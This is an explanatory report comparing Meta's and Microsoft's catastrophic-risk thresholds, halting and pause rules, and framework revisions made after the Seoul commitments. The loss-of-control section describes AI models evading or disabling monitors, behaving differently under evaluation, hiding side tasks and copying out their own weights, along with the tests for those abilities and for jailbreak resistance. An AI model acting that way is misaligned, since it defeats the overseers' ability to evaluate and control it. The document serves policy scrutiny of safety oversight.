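# Meta's and Microsoft's catastrophic-risk thresholds and what their executives say about the danger

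## What did Meta and Microsoft promise at Seoul?

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, Meta, Microsoft and fourteen other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), voluntary undertakings that the British and South Korean governments had secured. These commitments led Meta and Microsoft to each publish rules in February 2025 under which they would halt work on an AI model if they could not control its most severe risks.

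### Frontier models and safety frameworks

The signatories define frontier AI in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) as highly capable general-purpose AI that can do many kinds of task and is at least as capable as the best existing models. The definition includes no fixed measure of capability, so the standard rises whenever someone releases a better model. A company whose best model trails its competitors' could argue that it has no frontier model.

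A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. The company picks a severe risk, such as an untrained group making a known biological weapon. It works out how a model could help such a group (threat modelling) and lists the abilities the model would need, such as doctoral-level knowledge of biology. It then tests the model for those abilities and compares the results with a risk threshold, the level of risk or capability at which the framework requires a particular action. If the model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards (mitigations), such as training the model to refuse certain requests or restricting who can use it, and tests again. If the danger remains, the company withholds the model or stops developing it.

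The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines thresholds as "predefined notions of risk that indicate when additional action is warranted". Meta and Microsoft both belong to the Forum, an industry body. The word "predefined" is important because a company that sets a threshold early decides what is too dangerous before it has a finished product and money at stake.

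In a later report on how its members write their frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum describes two thresholds. A model first reaches an enabling capability threshold when it could help cause extreme harm if released without further safeguards. An acceptable deployment threshold then determines whether the company may release the safeguarded model or continue training it. For both thresholds, AI developers rely mostly on expert judgement because they have little history to draw on, whereas engineers can estimate the failure rate of a reactor component from past failures.

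Companies also have to choose a baseline. They can hold each model to a fixed standard, or count only the risk it adds to what other models and tools already make possible. A fixed standard may put a careful company at a disadvantage when its rivals take fewer precautions. Counting only the added risk can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep", where each new model adds a little risk and the total keeps rising.

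The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks of this kind in late 2023, and the research organisation METR published a primer on them. A 2023 UK government paper on emerging safety practices already described companies that set thresholds in advance and are prepared to pause development or deployment if the matching mitigations are missing.

Microsoft and other AI companies had also made voluntary commitments at a White House meeting in July 2023. The list that Microsoft (2023) published has fourteen items, including security, an annual transparency report and red-teaming (having experts attack a system to find its weaknesses), but it doesn't specify a level of risk at which the company would halt.

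### The wording of the commitments

The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. They include most of the large American developers, as well as companies from China, South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. On 7 February 2025 the UK government added more companies to the list, which the news service MLex (2025) identified as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai.

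The text has eight numbered paragraphs under three headings: managing risk, accountability and transparency. Two of the paragraphs matter most here.

Under Paragraph II, each company must set thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and check how close its models are to them. It should explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. According to a closing note, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The signatories did not agree on any common threshold. Each may define its own by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model, so two companies can both keep the promise with rules that are hard to compare.

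Paragraph IV covers what a company should do when a model reaches the threshold. It should continue developing and deploying the model only if the company itself assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the document's strongest promise, the signatories commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. The promise not to develop matters because a company that only kept a dangerous model off the market could still train it further, use it internally or have it stolen.

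The promise is strictly worded, but each company controls nearly all of its terms. The company sets the risk threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and judges whether its mitigations are good enough. An introductory passage also allows the signatories' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve with the science, provided they explain the changes publicly. Read literally, this includes the promise to halt, which is in paragraph IV. A signatory could therefore weaken its halting rule, publish its reasons, and say it was still acting within the Seoul commitments.

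The companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

The commitments are explicitly "voluntary". Companies face no penalty for missing that deadline or breaking any other part of the agreement, and nobody has the power to inspect them. The accountability section requires companies to assign roles and resources internally, and the transparency section requires them to report publicly on what they have done, with exceptions for sensitive commercial information. *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (Computer Weekly, 2024) reports that when the responsible British ministry was asked when it would push for mandatory rules, it replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

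Some supporters of the agreement saw this gap at once. In the UK government's press release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that regulation would have to accompany it. The release also includes statements from Microsoft and Meta, neither of which mentions halting. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called the commitments an important acknowledgement that safety frameworks must deal with risks at the frontier. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, spoke mostly about Llama 3, Meta's latest openly available model, and the value of wide access to the technology.

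Signing at Seoul did not guarantee that a company would publish a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, ten months after the Paris summit deadline. By then there were twenty signatories, and IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung were among those missing from METR's list. Signing therefore does not fully explain why Meta and Microsoft published theirs.

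*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' frameworks, found many of the published commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18%, and even a company that adopted every leading practice then in use among its peers would have scored only 54%.

### From Seoul to the companies' own documents

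Both companies said the documents they published in February 2025 originated in the Seoul commitments. In the first lines of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) described the document as "in line with" the commitments it had signed the previous May, and repeated the point in the accompanying announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025). Meta also borrowed wording from the commitments. It defined the models it covered in the same words as the Seoul definition of frontier AI, wrote of keeping risks within "tolerable levels", and described its thresholds as restricting development or release "in the extreme".

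Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) says that it "has its genesis" in the voluntary commitments that Microsoft and fifteen others made in May 2024.

Each company wrote its own rule for the extreme case. Meta said it would stop developing a model at its "critical" threshold if mitigation failed, and Microsoft said it would pause development and deployment until mitigation practices caught up with the risk. Both rules describe a halt that lasts until someone finds a remedy. That is a natural reading of the Seoul wording, although the wording itself is blunter.

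These acknowledgements are good evidence about timing and form but weaker evidence about motive, since a company that has promised a document by a certain date will naturally mention the promise when it publishes the document. Microsoft also had related procedures before Seoul. In October 2023, Microsoft (2023) told the UK government that it and OpenAI had jointly defined capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's release. It also said that the board responsible for these reviews had set up its processes in 2021, well before any outside commitment required them. Triggering a review is a much weaker commitment than promising to halt, but it suggests that the summit wasn't what first led Microsoft to think about thresholds.

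Both companies have since revised their documents, so the date of any quotation from them matters:

- **21 May 2024:** Meta and Microsoft sign the Seoul commitments.
- **February 2025:** Meta publishes its *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February, the week before the Paris summit. Microsoft publishes the first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* in the same month.
- **February 2026:** Microsoft revises its framework. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) keeps the pause rule and the reference to Seoul, and its change log links the update to new rules in the European Union, New York and California.
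- **April 2026:** Meta replaces its framework with a second version, dated 7 April, which it announced the next day in Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* the action at the critical threshold changes from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the reference to Seoul is gone.

### Three explanations

Some leaders of Meta and Microsoft have called fears of AI catastrophe exaggerated, so it is puzzling that the companies published documents promising to halt work on a model if it becomes too dangerous. Such a promise makes sense only if a model might become that dangerous.

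One possible explanation is that people with influence inside the company are really concerned that a future model could contribute to a catastrophe, and wrote the rules to guide the company's own conduct. They may still think a catastrophe is unlikely. If this explanation is right, the rules should affect decisions when a model comes near a threshold, and they should stay in place when outside pressure fades or following them becomes expensive.

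The companies may also publish frameworks simply because a law requires them to, or because their lawyers expect that one soon will. If so, the contents should follow the wording of the law, and revisions should cluster around the dates when legal duties begin. No law backed the Seoul commitments, so this explains the 2025 versions only if the companies wrote them with coming laws in mind. That is quite possible, since Bengio and others were already calling for regulation on the day the commitments were signed.

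The last explanation is that the company publishes the document to signal to others that it is responsible. The audience might be governments, customers, investors, possible recruits or the other signatories. Economists give special weight to a costly signal, which reveals a sincere intention because it would be too expensive for someone who lacked it. Holding back a valuable model while competitors release theirs would be expensive, and therefore far more convincing than a promise to halt in circumstances that may never arise, which costs little to publish. Signalling does not imply bad faith, because a company that is worried about its models also has reasons to let others know.

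All three explanations can be partly true of the same document. A safety researcher may have drafted a threshold out of worry, a lawyer may have approved it with European rules in mind, and a policy team may have timed its release for the Paris summit. The mix can also differ between the two companies and between versions, so an explanation that fits Meta's February 2025 text may fit its April 2026 text badly.

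## What would make Meta stop developing a model?

Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model that enabled an otherwise impossible attack, unless it found safeguards that removed the danger. The version of 7 April 2026 covers more kinds of danger and lowers the threshold for its upper risk levels, but it no longer uses the word "Stop".

### The outcomes Meta wanted to prevent

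In 2025 Meta based its risk thresholds on the harm a model could lead to, whereas some other AI companies base theirs on what a model can do. Meta listed catastrophic outcomes, which it defined as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harms that access to advanced AI could directly cause. For each outcome it described one or more threat scenarios, which are chains of events that could lead to the outcome, such as a group using a model in an attack. It then gave examples of the abilities a model would need to carry out a scenario. Meta argued that this approach avoids exaggerating the risk from knowledge that has both good and bad uses, because a model's expertise in biology, for example, doesn't by itself show that someone could use the model to make a weapon. It also expected the list of harms to change more slowly than models' abilities.

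The 2025 framework has six catastrophic outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three in chemical and biological weapons:

- A model automates an entire attack on a company network that follows the best security practices.
- A model finds and exploits critical, previously unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them.
- Criminals use a model to run long frauds and scams on a scale that does widespread economic damage.
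- People with low or moderate skills obtain known biological or chemical weapons of medium impact.
- Highly skilled people obtain high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known ones.
- Highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

The threat scenarios make these more specific. In the network attack, the model has to run the whole operation, from breaking in to stealing the company's secrets or holding its data to ransom, and do it quickly or for much less than criminals charge for such services on the black market. The software flaws have to be ones that would take a team of human experts an average of a month or more to find. For the weapons that less skilled people might obtain, Meta describes small groups that learn enough science to complete complicated laboratory work. To help them, a model would need graduate-level knowledge of biology and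 chemistry, doctoral-level skill in the relevant speciality, and the ability to explain technical material to a non-expert. Meta left out the detailed steps because it was still working out how to balance transparency and security.

An outcome had to meet four criteria to be on the list. It had to be plausible, meaning that Meta could trace a path from the model to the harm and simulate at least one scenario along it. It had to be catastrophic. It had to be "net new", meaning that it could not already be brought about with existing tools at the same scale, by the same kind of attacker or at the same cost. It also had to be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people would feel its effects at once or have no feasible way to repair them.

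These criteria exclude harm that builds up slowly and can be partly repaired, as well as any danger that nobody can yet simulate. The 2025 list of outcomes doesn't include loss of control, where people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta said it wanted to focus on the most urgent outcomes instead of spreading its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks".

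Under the "net new" criterion, existing tools include AI models that other companies have already released. Meta also said it might remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria. Read literally, this means that once a competitor's model let criminals automate a type of attack, the attack would no longer be net new and Meta could take it off the list.

### Three risk levels

Meta sorted models into three levels in 2025 and attached an action to each.

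Meta may release a moderate-risk model, which gives an attacker no significant uplift. Uplift is extra ability beyond the tools and information an attacker already has.

A high-risk model gives significant uplift but doesn't enable anyone to carry out a whole threat scenario. Meta's stated action for such a model is "Do not release", and only a core research team may have access, which also keeps the model out of Meta's own products. These restrictions can be temporary, because Meta then adds safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate.

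Meta's stated action for a critical-risk model is "Stop development". A model is critical-risk if it would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned deployment.

The reference to planned deployment matters a lot for Meta, which said in the same document that it intended to keep releasing models openly. That means publishing a model's trained parameters, or weights, so that others can run and alter it. They can then train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, so a safeguard that works in a chatbot on Meta's own servers may be useless in an open release. A model could therefore be rated critical if Meta planned to publish its weights, but lower if Meta planned to keep them private. Changing the release plan is a legitimate way to reduce risk, and Meta would usually give up far less by doing so than by halting development.

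Meta gave no numbers for any level. It said the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough to measure uplift definitively, so experts would deliberate over the evidence and senior managers would approve the result. Meta would weigh benefits as well as risks when deciding how to develop and release models below the critical level, but it made no such allowance for critical models.

### Can any model "uniquely enable" an attack?

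Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome. It said a model is critical if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

Suppose Meta trains a model that can guide an untrained group through making a known biological weapon. If nothing else can give the group that help, the scenario would not occur without Meta's model, and the model is critical. Now suppose a competitor already offers a model with the same ability. The group could use that model instead, so the scenario could occur without Meta's, and Meta has no duty to stop. If the competitor used the same test, it could cite Meta's model and would have no duty to stop either.

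The "but for" test of causation in law has the same problem. If two people each start a fire that would have burned down a house on its own, neither is responsible under a strict "but for" test, because the house would have burned down without that person's fire. In such cases, American courts have often asked instead whether each fire was a substantial factor in the damage. In 2026, Meta moved to a test similar to the substantial factor test.

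Some models could still meet the 2025 test. The most obvious is the first model with a dangerous ability. A later model could also meet it if the competitor's safeguards work. A group that can't get the competitor's model to help might succeed with one whose weights Meta has published, and Meta's release would then make the difference. But Meta would have to show that the group could find no way around those safeguards, and the framework doesn't explain how assessors should treat a model that is dangerous but hard to misuse.

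The first model with a given ability might also be critical only briefly. If competitors' models gained the same ability a few months later, the scenario could occur without Meta's model, and Meta could resume developing it even though it was no safer.

A reasonable argument for the test is that withholding a model that gives attackers nothing they don't already have prevents no attacks and deprives everyone else of the model's benefits. The argument is weaker when several companies rely on it, because each new model gives attackers another chance to find one with poor safeguards. This is a form of the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about.

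Some dangerous models that fall outside Meta's critical level may not be rated high either. Meta described a high-risk model as one that does not enable a whole threat scenario, so a model that enables one, but not uniquely, fits neither level's description. Assessors would probably rate it high, but that isn't certain. In Meta's uplift studies, experimenters compare people who have the new model with people who have only existing resources, including existing AI models. If those resources included a competitor's equally capable model, the experimenters might find little uplift, and a model that could help someone make a weapon might be rated moderate.

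The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, asked in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* what would happen if a small group of human experts could also design the weapon. Meta's scenarios partly address this objection because they specify the attacker's skill. Even if experts can make a weapon, untrained people may still need the model to do so. The objection is stronger for the scenarios about highly skilled groups, who may well be able to make the weapon without the model.

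The Center also objected that a model had to have "all of [the] enabling capabilities" for a threat, so a model that helped with a single important step would be exempt from some of the required safeguards. This is right about the critical level but less fair to the framework as a whole, because a model that greatly improves an attacker's performance on one key task can be high-risk, and Meta then has to reduce the risk before release.

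### The procedure at the critical level

Even a model that appears to meet the test doesn't bring development to a permanent end. Meta would pause development and go through four steps:

1. It adds safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate, as far as possible.
2. It examines whether anything else still prevents the catastrophic outcome.
3. If something does, it adds new threat scenarios to the framework and tests the model again to find the right level.
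4. If nothing does, it keeps looking for safeguards and does not develop the model further until it has identified adequate ones.

The third step gives Meta a way to end the halt. Meta reasons that a threat scenario covers only one essential part of the path to a catastrophe. For example, a model might guide a group through all the laboratory work for a dangerous pathogen while the group still had no idea how to spread it. Meta could then add a scenario about spreading the pathogen and find that the model doesn't help with it. Under the framework, the model "can move to the High threshold" at that point, even though it is as capable as before and only Meta's list of scenarios has changed. Meta still couldn't release the model without safeguards, but it could go back to developing it.

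Meta may have good reason to revise the list. Nobody can foresee every obstacle an attacker will face, and a company that has misjudged a scenario should be able to correct the mistake. But although Meta set its thresholds in advance, it would be looking for reasons to lower the risk level just when a halt had become expensive, and no outsider would have to agree. The revised scenario would presumably appear in the published framework, but Meta did not promise to announce that a model had reached the critical level before the revision.

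The procedure is also hard to reconcile with the definition of critical, which requires only one scenario that is potentially sufficient for a catastrophe. The model still enables the original scenario after Meta adds a second one. Moving the model down from critical makes sense only if Meta has decided that the original scenario was not sufficient, and the procedure doesn't require Meta to explain that decision.

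Meta also limited what it would spend on protecting a model it had stopped developing. The model's files would still exist, and a thief could use them without any of Meta's safeguards. At the critical level, Meta restricts access to a small number of experts and protects the model against hacking and theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". This wording would allow Meta to decide that a stronger defence costs too much. It doesn't limit the duty to stop development, and a company may be wise not to promise complete protection against a large state's intelligence service. But at the high level, Meta promises protections against hacking and theft without this limit, so its promise is more heavily qualified for the more dangerous models. Meta kept this difference in 2026.

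### What changed in April 2026

Meta renamed the document the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and changed both the tests and the actions at every level. The main changes are listed in a log at the end.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. **Stop development.** | Continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. **Develop with mitigations.** |
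| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable a threat scenario. **Do not release.** | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. **Deploy with mitigations.** |
| Moderate (since 2026, "moderate or lower") | The model gives no significant uplift. **Release.** | The model could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario. **Deploy.** |

A model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in that outcome. This largely solves the problem of the competitor's model, since two models can both be material factors in the same attack. Meta also changed "would" to "could", so assessors no longer need to be confident that the model would make the difference.

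Meta also changed the baseline. An outcome now counts as net new if people cannot bring it about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". It therefore still counts even if a competitor's model already makes it possible. The cyber scenarios now compare the cost of an attack with its cost if frontier AI did not exist, whereas the 2025 scenarios used black-market prices. However, Meta did not apply the new baseline to its definition of an uplift study, which still gives the control group existing AI models.

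"Uniquely enable" remains as one of two ways to reach the critical level. Meta still defines it as being an essential controlling factor, but it deleted the sentence about a scenario that would not occur without this particular model. It also says this route includes new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity it cannot estimate with current methods. In 2025 it had no rule for risks it couldn't measure.

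The other way a model can reach the critical level is by posing a risk of harm during development, before Meta deploys it. For chemical and biological risks, Meta includes cases in which someone steals the model's weights, its own staff use the model, or the model acts autonomously. This makes high and critical hard to tell apart, because a model that could help weapon-makers if Meta deployed it could also help them if they stole it. Taken literally, Meta's definition makes nearly every high-risk model in this area critical too, unless Meta is confident that nobody will steal it. In practice, a model's level may depend on how highly Meta rates its own security.

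Meta also changed some of the six original outcomes. The network in the first cyber outcome now needs only the security typical of its kind, not the best available, which makes the outcome easier to reach. But all three cyber outcomes now require large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta also extended the outcome about weapons equivalent to known biological weapons to cover chemical weapons as well.

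Meta's 2026 definition of a frontier model can apply to models that trail competitors' models, which the Seoul wording left out. In its 2025 list of terms, Meta had counted only models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence. A model now counts if it is likely to be more capable than Meta's own earlier models in one of the risk areas, if Meta used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it, or if it is likely to match a model that Meta has already found could, without safeguards, substantially contribute to a catastrophe.

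### Loss of control

The largest addition is loss of control, which has two outcomes. One is that Meta can no longer evaluate an AI system's safety before deploying it. This could happen because AI development speeds up and new abilities appear faster than staff can test for them, or because a model behaves differently in tests than in use. The other is that Meta can no longer monitor a system in operation, because the system disables its monitors or learns to evade them.

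Both outcomes are failures of control rather than catastrophes in themselves. Meta explains that many paths to disaster involve the same few failures, which it can test for even though it may not be able to foresee the final harm. In a footnote, it writes that once a system stops performing as intended, "we assume that catastrophic harm would eventually materialize". It also considers it unrealistic to assume that a system people could no longer control would always perform as intended. In 2025, Meta mentioned deception only as something that could make test results unreliable.

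Meta lists other dangers that it wants to investigate but doesn't yet count as catastrophic outcomes. They include AI-controlled drone swarms, people gradually losing the ability to review AI decisions, and models that copy their own weights out of the company's systems. The list also includes nuclear and radiological weapons, though Meta notes that the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting the materials, which expert information from a model would not provide.

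### The example numbers

Version 2 has the numbers that the 2025 version lacked, though Meta presents them as examples that it may revise. Meta uses some to decide whether a model needs harder tests, and others as standards that the model's safeguards or behaviour must meet.

For cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges, in which a model has to break into a single weakly defended machine or solve a self-contained puzzle. It measures the model's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If that chance is below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates the model's cyber risk moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk high and doesn't deploy the model until harder tests are complete. In one of these tests, the model attacks a realistic company network, and completing the attack from start to finish once in ten attempts,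 without setting off any alarms, would be enough for a high rating.

Meta's figures for biology measure how well a model's safeguards work. They are based on BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could help someone develop biological weapons. Before an external deployment, a model that Meta has rated above moderate must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time. The minimum falls to 40% when testers use common methods of getting around the safeguards, so a model could give unsafe answers to three in five requests in those tests and still meet the example standard. Meta says that this is only part of what it requires and that it may raise the figures for more capable models.

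One screen for loss of control tests whether a model can consistently complete, on its own, software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. Others test whether it can deliberately perform differently in an evaluation, or carry out a hidden side task without doing its main task worse. A model that can do any of these things goes on to harder tests, such as research work typical of a senior engineer at Meta. Meta also tests how such a model tends to behave. It should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and show misaligned behaviour in no more than 50% of cases on a test of AI agents.

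These numbers make the framework easier to check than the 2025 version, but none of them marks the critical level, so the decision that could lead to a halt still depends on judgement. In loss of control, for example, Meta uses further threat modelling and a written safety argument to decide whether a model's risk is high or critical.

### Who decides

In 2025 an unnamed "leadership team" approved releases. Meta now gives the responsibility to two officers, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. They assign a model's risk level before Meta adds safeguards, and either may ask for more tests or further mitigations. The Chief AI Officer must approve deployment.

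This makes it clearer whom to hold responsible, but it doesn't make the decision independent. The Director reports to the Chief AI Officer, and nobody outside the company has to approve the decision. Meta's board oversees compliance in general terms. Employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, with a promise of protection from retaliation, but their reports go to an internal governance team and the same two officers.

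Meta also promises to publish a preparedness report on each frontier model, with its test results and the reasons for deploying it. Outsiders can use the report to check the decision afterward, but they have no say in it beforehand. If Meta halted a model and never deployed it, there might be no public report at all.

### Did Meta drop its promise to halt?

In the blog post announcing the new version, Meta called it "significantly updated and more rigorous". The company said it had broadened the risks it evaluates, strengthened its deployment decisions and introduced the new reports. It did not mention the change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

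That change appears only in the framework and its log, where Meta gives no reason for it. In the same document, Meta promises to record a justification in the log for future updates. The Seoul commitments allowed signatories to change their approach if they explained the changes publicly. Meta has been open about what it changed, but has explained the lower bar and the wider range of risks much better than the removal of the word "Stop".

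There is a good case that Meta dropped the halt. It removed the sentence "we will stop development" from the introduction, and it also removed the instruction not to develop a model further until it has identified adequate safeguards. According to the log, all the thresholds "now permit proceeding" with sufficient mitigations. Under the new table, Meta can continue development at the critical level if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but it doesn't define "acceptable". It also removed the sentence that limited the weighing of benefits to models below the critical level. A manager who wanted to continue could argue that a large benefit made a larger risk acceptable.

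The explanation below the table suggests the opposite. In section 3.3, Meta writes that it "will only continue development" of a critical model if its risk assessments are complete and safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It also describes the strict security that a critical model needs as "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers could no longer work with the model freely.

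The new rule is stricter than the old one in one respect. Meta must now define, implement and validate adequate safeguards before it resumes development, whereas in 2025 it only had to identify them. Meta also deleted the procedure for adding a threat scenario and lowering the model's risk level to high, but it can still revise its scenarios and reassess models under the new version.

The old promise was also conditional. "Stop" meant stopping until Meta had a remedy, and a high-risk model under the "Do not release" rule could be released once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. Much of the change is therefore in emphasis, with the new names describing what Meta may do if its safeguards work instead of what it must do if they don't.

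On balance, the text seems to keep the halt as a condition on further development. But the promise is less dependable than before, because the table and the explanation set different standards. The explanation requires the risk to be moderate or lower, while the table requires only "acceptable levels", and the introduction refers readers to the table for the measures Meta will take. In 2025, the introduction and the table both said that development would stop. Meta could settle the matter by putting the wording of section 3.3 into the table.

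Meta has applied its lower threshold, the one for high-risk models. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the company could not rule out that the model was high-risk in both cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. It released the model in July after concluding that safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower. This case doesn't test the rule for halting development, which applies only at the critical level.

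Version 2 still appears to be in force. The July report cites it, and *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an October assessment that uses the same three risk areas and the same levels. The *Document monitoring timeline* from the website tracker ConductAtlas records edits in July 2026 to Meta's web page about the 2025 framework, but they only replaced links to recent company news. Meta has promised to update the framework at least every twelve months, so the next version is due by April 2027.

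## What would make Microsoft pause, and how do the two companies' rules compare?

Microsoft would pause work on a model if it found a risk that its safeguards could not reduce enough. It has not changed this rule since February 2025. The rule covers more cases than Meta's, because a model doesn't have to reach the highest risk level before Microsoft must pause. But Microsoft gives its assessors a lot of discretion in rating a model's risk, and they may consider what other companies' models can already do.

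### The capabilities Microsoft tracks

Meta starts from the harms it wants to prevent and works back to the model. Microsoft starts from what the model can do. In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft tracks three "high-risk capabilities":

- giving significant uplift to someone who wants to develop and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- giving significant uplift to someone who wants to carry out highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
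- completing expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research and development.

Microsoft chose these because it thought they could emerge in the short to medium term, and it left "longer-term or more speculative capabilities" to its researchers. Meta gave a similar reason in 2025 for concentrating on the most urgent outcomes, but Microsoft included nuclear and radiological weapons, which Meta still only lists for further study. Microsoft also treated autonomy as a danger with its own risk levels, whereas Meta mentioned automated AI research in 2025 only as a possible way to speed up improvement in a model's other abilities.

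The framework applies to models that Microsoft develops itself and, since 2026, to other companies' models that it substantially retrains. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* gives the example of MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model that Microsoft released in public preview in August 2026. The promise to pause does not cover other developers' models that Microsoft offers customers through its Foundry platform, although its general AI governance programme does.

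### From the first screening to approval

Microsoft begins with a leading indicator assessment, which uses general benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to screen for six abilities: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. Microsoft regards these as precursors of the dangerous capabilities it tracks, though none is dangerous in itself. It uses only difficult benchmarks, on which the best models typically score below 70%, because a test that every model passes can't reveal a jump in ability. Microsoft intends to make this assessment test for the dangerous capabilities more directly once better tests exist.

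In 2025, Microsoft screened any model that its teams intended or expected to reach the frontier, and any model whose initial training took more than 10^26 computing operations. It screened these models during initial training, afterward, and again before deployment. It then repeated the screening at least every six months, because later training and new tools can make an existing model more capable.

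A model goes on to the next stage only if it shows "frontier capabilities". Microsoft defined these in a 2025 footnote as a significant jump beyond the best existing performance in one of the six abilities, or performance above the existing best in most of them. Read literally, this excludes a model that only equals its strongest competitor. If a competitor's model could already help someone make a weapon, Microsoft might build one just as dangerous and never have to test it for that danger. Meta's "uniquely enable" test has a similar weakness, but Meta applies it after testing a model for dangerous abilities, whereas Microsoft's footnote could prevent that testing.

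The next stage is a deeper capability assessment. Testers check directly for the tracked capabilities and try to bring out everything the model can do. They may train it further on the task, connect it to useful tools or have several copies work together. Microsoft says they should allow for the resources that real attackers would have. A criminal group may put more effort into a model than a tester with limited time.

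Assessors then combine the test results with other factors in what Microsoft calls a holistic risk assessment. They consider the safeguards in the product around the model, anything in society that might prevent the harm, and how much uplift the model gives beyond "currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models".

The model then receives a score of low, medium, high or critical for each tracked capability, before Microsoft adds safeguards. If every score is low or medium, Microsoft may deploy the model under its ordinary rules. A high or critical score requires "further review and mitigations".

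Some of these mitigations protect the model from theft. At the high level, Microsoft encrypts the weights, restricts access to them and has experts try to steal them, to stop most cybercrime groups and disloyal employees. At the critical level, it promises its strongest security but admits that security practices must improve before they can protect such models effectively. It expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and limits on how fast data can leave the network, so that a thief could not quickly copy the weights.

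Other mitigations limit what users can do with the model. Microsoft trains it to refuse dangerous requests, watches for abuse, and may release it to trusted users first. Microsoft then tests the model again. The new scores must be low or medium; otherwise, Microsoft has to improve the safeguards.

Finally, staff send a recommendation to the "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance. The recommendation has to show that the risk is now low or medium, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The officers make the final decision, and must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to discover the full extent of the model's abilities.

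Under these conditions, a model must meet both the risk limit and the benefit test, so a large benefit cannot make up for a high risk score. Meta's 2026 table is less clear on this point.

Microsoft doesn't name the officers in the framework, and it allows them to delegate the decision. They may well be its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who, according to Microsoft's 2026 transparency report, lead the Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly to oversee the company's AI governance. The board and Microsoft's internal auditors also oversee the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 assessment of twelve companies, found that only Microsoft indicated it already had a procedure for such audits, and therefore rated it best in class for this. The auditors are independent of the teams they check, but they work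 for Microsoft.

### What counts as high or critical

Microsoft used the same definitions in both versions of the framework:

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | The model meaningfully helps an expert to develop and deliver a new kind of weapon, or someone with a general scientific education to develop and deliver a known one. | The model meaningfully helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known one. |
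| Cyberattacks | The model meaningfully helps attackers of low to medium skill to create and carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks. | The model meaningfully helps a low-skilled attacker to find and exploit major flaws, or enables a well-resourced expert to use new and effective methods against well-defended targets. |
| Autonomy | The model completes a range of general tasks that would take a person several days, or does the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level, without help. | The model fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour, and greatly accelerates it. |

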